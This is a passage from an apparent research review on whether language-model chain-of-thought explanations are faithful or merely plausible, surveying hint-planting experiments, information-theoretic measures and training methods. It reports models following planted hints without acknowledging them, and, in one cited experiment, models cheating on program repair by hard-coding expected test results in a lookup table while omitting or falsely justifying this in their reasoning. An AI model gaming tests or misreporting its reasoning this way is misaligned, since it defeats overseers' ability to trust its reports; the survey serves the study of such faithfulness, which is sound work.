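|m − 5%| + |m − 60%| ≥ 55 percentage points.

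A model that credits the hint 5% of the time matches the rate in natural explanations but is 55 points below the true rate. At 30%, it is 25 points above the natural rate and 30 points below the true one. At 60%, it matches the true rate, but a detector can tell its texts from natural ones at least 77.5% of the time. The model may also credit the hint in the wrong texts. If it credited the hint in a random 60% of them, it would be right about the hint's role 52% of the time.

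Both figures behind this bound can change. Training can lower the 60% by making the model rely less on hints. A developer can change the 5% by choosing a different standard for natural explanations, such as those of people asked to report everything that influenced them. The 5% describes how people usually write, so the bound concerns distributional realism, and a reader may still find a text that openly relies on a professor's opinion quite convincing.

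In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that the push for more plausible explanations, driven mainly by demand for user-friendly interfaces, may make those explanations less faithful. They offer no proof, and their argument depends on whether people would find a model's real reasons natural. Siegel and colleagues think there is probably no conflict for an accurate model on ordinary common-sense tasks. They are more worried about cases where people would disapprove of the real reasons, such as deception or demographic bias.

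*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. It compared the concepts an explanation implies were influential with those that actually affect the model's answer when a second model changes them in the question. On a social bias task, some explanations hid the influence of the bias. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

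A conflict can also arise if the explanation is too short to name the causes of the answer. Suppose 1,024 equally likely combinations of factors could have produced an answer, but the model has only 16 stock explanations. A reader who sees only the explanation can identify the right combination at most 1.6% of the time. Ten yes-or-no statements would distinguish all 1,024. A full record of the calculations inside a large network would be too long for anyone to read, but naming a hint takes only a few words.

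### Following information from prompt to answer

None of the formal work from 2026 proves a conflict between convincing and faithful reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives the closest account of process faithfulness. It describes faithful reasoning as information flowing from the prompt to the chain of thought, and from there to the answer. When a hint affects the answer without appearing in the chain of thought, information flows directly from the prompt to the answer.

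They require a faithful text to be sufficient, complete and necessary. A text is sufficient if it largely determines the answer, so that H(A|C), the uncertainty about the answer given the text, is low. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the text provides, so that the mutual information I(P;A|C) is close to zero. It is necessary if changing the text changes the answer.

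Suppose a hint points to either of two answers with equal probability and the model always follows it. If the model writes the same vague paragraph every time, H(A|C) and I(P;A|C) are both one bit, and the text is neither sufficient nor complete. If the paragraph names the hinted answer, both quantities are zero. To test necessity, a researcher has to change the answer named in the text and check whether the model's final answer changes.

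A misleading text can pass all three tests, because they cover how the answer follows from the text but not why the model wrote that text. For example, the hint might lead the model to write a false derivation of B and then copy B from its last line. The text then determines the answer, the prompt has no further effect, and changing the last line changes the answer, yet the text never mentions the hint.

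Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by how uncertain a separate model is about the answer when it has only the reasoning text. For the other two properties, they sometimes block the answer's access to the prompt or the reasoning text and measure how the answer's probabilities change. Alternatively, they use gradients to calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the text.

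They tried the measurements on two models, Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using difficult science questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Four leading language models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for the other model. The uncertainty and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the measure that blocks access to the text reversed the order. This is a weak check, since chance alone would rank two models correctly half the time.

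### Reasoning that loses touch with the evidence

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, to language models that debate by rewriting one another's arguments. If E is the evidence and Oᵗ is the text after round t, then

I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E;Oᵗ),

so another round can't add information about the evidence. For example, suppose the evidence is a single yes or no, and each rewriting reverses it 10% of the time. The first version carries 0.53 bits about the evidence. The second is wrong 18% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. If the second writer could reread the evidence, its error rate could return to 10%.

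The proof has four conditions: every step uses the same model parameters, the evidence appears only at the start, each step depends only on the output of the previous one, and the agents' outputs are combined symmetrically. Shin conjectures that the bound also covers a single model's chain of thought, in which case longer reasoning would lose more of the evidence, but says this still needs testing. An ordinary language model can use the whole prompt each time it produces a token, which breaks the third condition. The direct route from prompt to answer, which Jia and colleagues treat as a possible shortcut, also keeps the evidence available.

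Where the bound applies, the loss can be zero, for instance if every agent quotes the evidence in full. The bound measures how much a text reveals about the evidence, which is closer to source faithfulness than to process faithfulness, and it does not involve plausibility.

The limit is stricter for very short outputs. A verdict chosen from K options carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 1.6 bits for three options, however much evidence there is.

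Shin also tested debate, using 300 scientific claims. One form of debate kept 88% of the accuracy a model had without debate, but a score for how well the evidence supported the reasoning fell by 43%. When the agents decided by majority vote, the score fell to 1.7% of its original value, as one would expect if little remains except the verdict. A method that sent the agents back to the evidence in every round kept 98% of the original score.

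### Dependence between the steps

A third approach examines the steps inside a chain of thought. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, have a language model draw a graph of which earlier steps each step logically needs. They also measure how much the model's prediction of each step depends on the earlier ones. Dependence on steps the graph doesn't list as needed counts as unfaithful, and dependence in steps that don't lead to the answer counts as inefficient. The table gives an invented example with ten bits of total dependence.

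| | On needed steps | On other steps |
|---|---|---|
| In steps that lead to the answer | 6 bits | 1 bit |
| In dead ends | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Unfaithfulness is the right-hand column's share of the total, 20%, and inefficiency is the bottom row's share, 30%. A model can therefore be faithful but inefficient if it writes down a detour and actually follows it.

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues told a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that an expert agreed with its answer and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that combine several facts. Across the models and tasks, neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to correctness.

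The result depends on how well a language model constructs the graph. The definition also takes the problem as given and counts only dependence between steps, so it leaves out any direct effect of the prompt on the answer. The second dimension is efficiency rather than plausibility, so the measure can't show whether faithful reasoning is less convincing.

### Tests with planted hints

Most of the evidence on process faithfulness comes from changing the prompt or the reasoning and observing the effect on the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as always making option A the correct answer in the worked examples. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their explanations didn't mention it.

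Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model asked to decide whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throw-ins. Someone who saw only one of these explanations might find it convincing.

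In another 2023 study, Tamera Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning itself, by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably not needed the text. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. This tests only causal faithfulness, since a model that can answer without writing out its reasoning may still describe that reasoning accurately.

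Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. According to Young, they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

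In *Lie to Me*, Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and similar hints, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases with a written hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint and relied on it in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% for the same cases.

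| Hint | Judged by Claude | Keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Yanda Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Some of the switches may also have been coincidences, because any change to a prompt can change the answer. A model can't fairly be expected to acknowledge a hint that had no effect.

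A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. In a companion analysis, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer had no mention in either place. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment when they answer. But a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword search doesn't distinguish a passing mention from an admission that the hint mattered.

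Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on how it uses the hint. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often used a plain answer given as a hint without mentioning it, but were more likely to write out a hint that was given as an equation. A model may have to work through the equation in the text to use it. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

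Experiments with planted hints show what models can leave out, but they don't measure how often models do so in ordinary use. Shin cites rates of unfaithful reasoning between 0.04% and 13% for seven leading models. The hint experiments also measure only one of the two gaps in the triangle inequality, because they don't test how often people would credit the same hints or how convincing readers find the texts.

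### Measuring both qualities on the same explanations

A few studies have measured both qualities. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models label a film review as positive or negative, or decide how two sentences were related. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to change its own label. An edit counted as faithful if the model gave the edited text a different label, and as human-like to the extent that the changes fell within passages that people had marked as evidence.

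Model size correlated with both faithfulness (0.87) and human-likeness (0.78), and each doubling in size was associated with a 12-point rise in faithfulness. But when instructed to identify the main evidence before editing, the models made edits that were more human-like and less faithful. The instruction apparently led them to change the words that people would consider important, even where other words had more effect on the model's output.

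This is the most direct sign of a conflict in these studies, but it comes from comparing prompts on the same models. Larger models improved on both measures, so the smaller ones had not reached a general limit. A changed label is only partial evidence of faithfulness, because the edit may have added a reason for the new label without changing the reason for the original one. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that such explanations can be highly faithful but need to be checked individually.

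Two other studies found that plausibility and faithfulness tend to go together. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), GPT-4o rated how plausible explanations were, and its ratings correlated positively with a faithfulness score based on changing the internal activity of the model that wrote them, though the sample was small. *LExT* (2025) compared models on medical questions. Llama and Gemma scored high on both qualities, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron scored low on both.

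Plausibility and faithfulness can be positively correlated across models and still conflict within one model, as with fluency and accuracy in translation. A more capable model may write explanations that are better in every respect than a weaker model's, but they may still become less faithful when a prompt or a reward pushes the model toward what people expect.

### Why the tests disagree

Because the tests rest on different assumptions, their conclusions vary across tasks and models, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes. In Young's experiment, even the choice of judge changed the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for faithfulness under the keyword method (98.9%) but seventh when Claude was the judge (68.3%).

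Human judges may not be able to settle whether a chain of thought is faithful. Shin asked people to rate the faithfulness of reasoning in Korean and English, and agreement between the raters was barely better than chance.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into questions and checking whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the answer. In one case, a model was 99.8% confident that a text left open whether a man was outdoors. When the researchers added "greyish" before "building", the model became 93.8% confident that he was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention "greyish".

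An earlier version of this test counted only how many of the influential words an explanation mentioned, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. Later versions measure the correlation between how influential a word is and whether the explanation mentions it, which a model can't raise by mentioning everything. But this correlation depends on how rare influential words are. On one task, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of a large Qwen model.

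For example, suppose that short explanations mention 60% of the influential words and 10% of the others, while long explanations mention 90% and 40%. If influential words are as common as other words, the correlation is 0.52 for both. If there is one influential word for every hundred others, the correlation is 0.16 for the short explanations and 0.10 for the long ones, so the short ones seem more faithful even though the explanations haven't changed.

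Siegel and colleagues therefore ask each model for explanations of several lengths and measure, across all lengths, how well the words mentioned in the explanations match the words that influenced the answer. By this measure and the older ones, more accurate models were more faithful, and so were larger models within each family. Young found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness, but compared models from nine families with different training and used misleading hints instead of ordinary questions.

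Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanation helps another model predict its behavior. Raising reasoning from none to high improved this measure slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not at all for GPT-5.2.

### Training for faithful reasoning

Young reports that in experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues, rewarding models only for correct answers made them mention hints somewhat more often, but the gains soon leveled off. When training taught the models to exploit a hint for reward, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

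Jia and colleagues kept the reward and changed how training updates the model. In one experiment, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong guesses more often and seldom mentioned them, and its accuracy leveled off near 75%. Jia and colleagues tried four alternatives. In one, CoT Gradient, only the positions in the reasoning text contribute directly to the parameter updates. Another blocks the answer's direct access to the prompt during the update.

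All four made the model mention the guess much more often. To check whether the mentions affected the answer, Jia and colleagues changed the guess either in the prompt or in the reasoning text and compared the effects. After ordinary training, the guess in the prompt increasingly determined the answer. With CoT Gradient, the guess in the reasoning text had at least about as much influence as the one in the prompt. CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong, so training had changed the computation as well as the description.

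In a second experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by storing the expected results in a lookup table, and passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the table almost never appeared in the reasoning. With CoT Gradient, the table usually appeared, although the models continued to cheat.

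Even this disclosure was incomplete. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a reader can find the trick in the chain of thought, but the reason given for it is false. The lookup table is presented as a corrected version of the original program, which supposedly can't handle empty or invalid input.

The improvement also carried over to hints that the model hadn't encountered in training. Jia and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ordinary mathematics problems and then tested it with wrong hints. CoT Gradient and ordinary training produced similar accuracy without hints and similar rates of following wrong ones. But ordinary training made the reasoning less likely to reflect the hints the model followed, while with CoT Gradient about 90% of the reasoning texts in those cases reflected the hint at least implicitly. The experiments didn't measure whether the more faithful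 reasoning was less convincing.

Liu and colleagues had less success with training based on their graph. Training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own correct solutions raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.7% to 78.2%, but also raised its unfaithfulness from 17.3% to 19.8%. Adding a term for faithfulness lowered unfaithfulness only to 19.7%. When they also removed dead ends from the training texts, unfaithfulness fell to 18.3%, still above the original 17.3%, and accuracy was 78.8%.

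*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding agreement between a model's descriptions of itself and its behavior. For example, if a model writes that a hint made no difference, a developer can remove the hint and check whether the answer stays the same. If the answer changes, training can correct either the description or the behavior. Rewarding reasoning text for how good it looks involves no such check, and can make the text a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer.

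A reward based on behavior still depends on the quality of the test. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measure might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, the kinds of words the test inserts. If training also rewarded human approval, a model might learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would object to the real reason.
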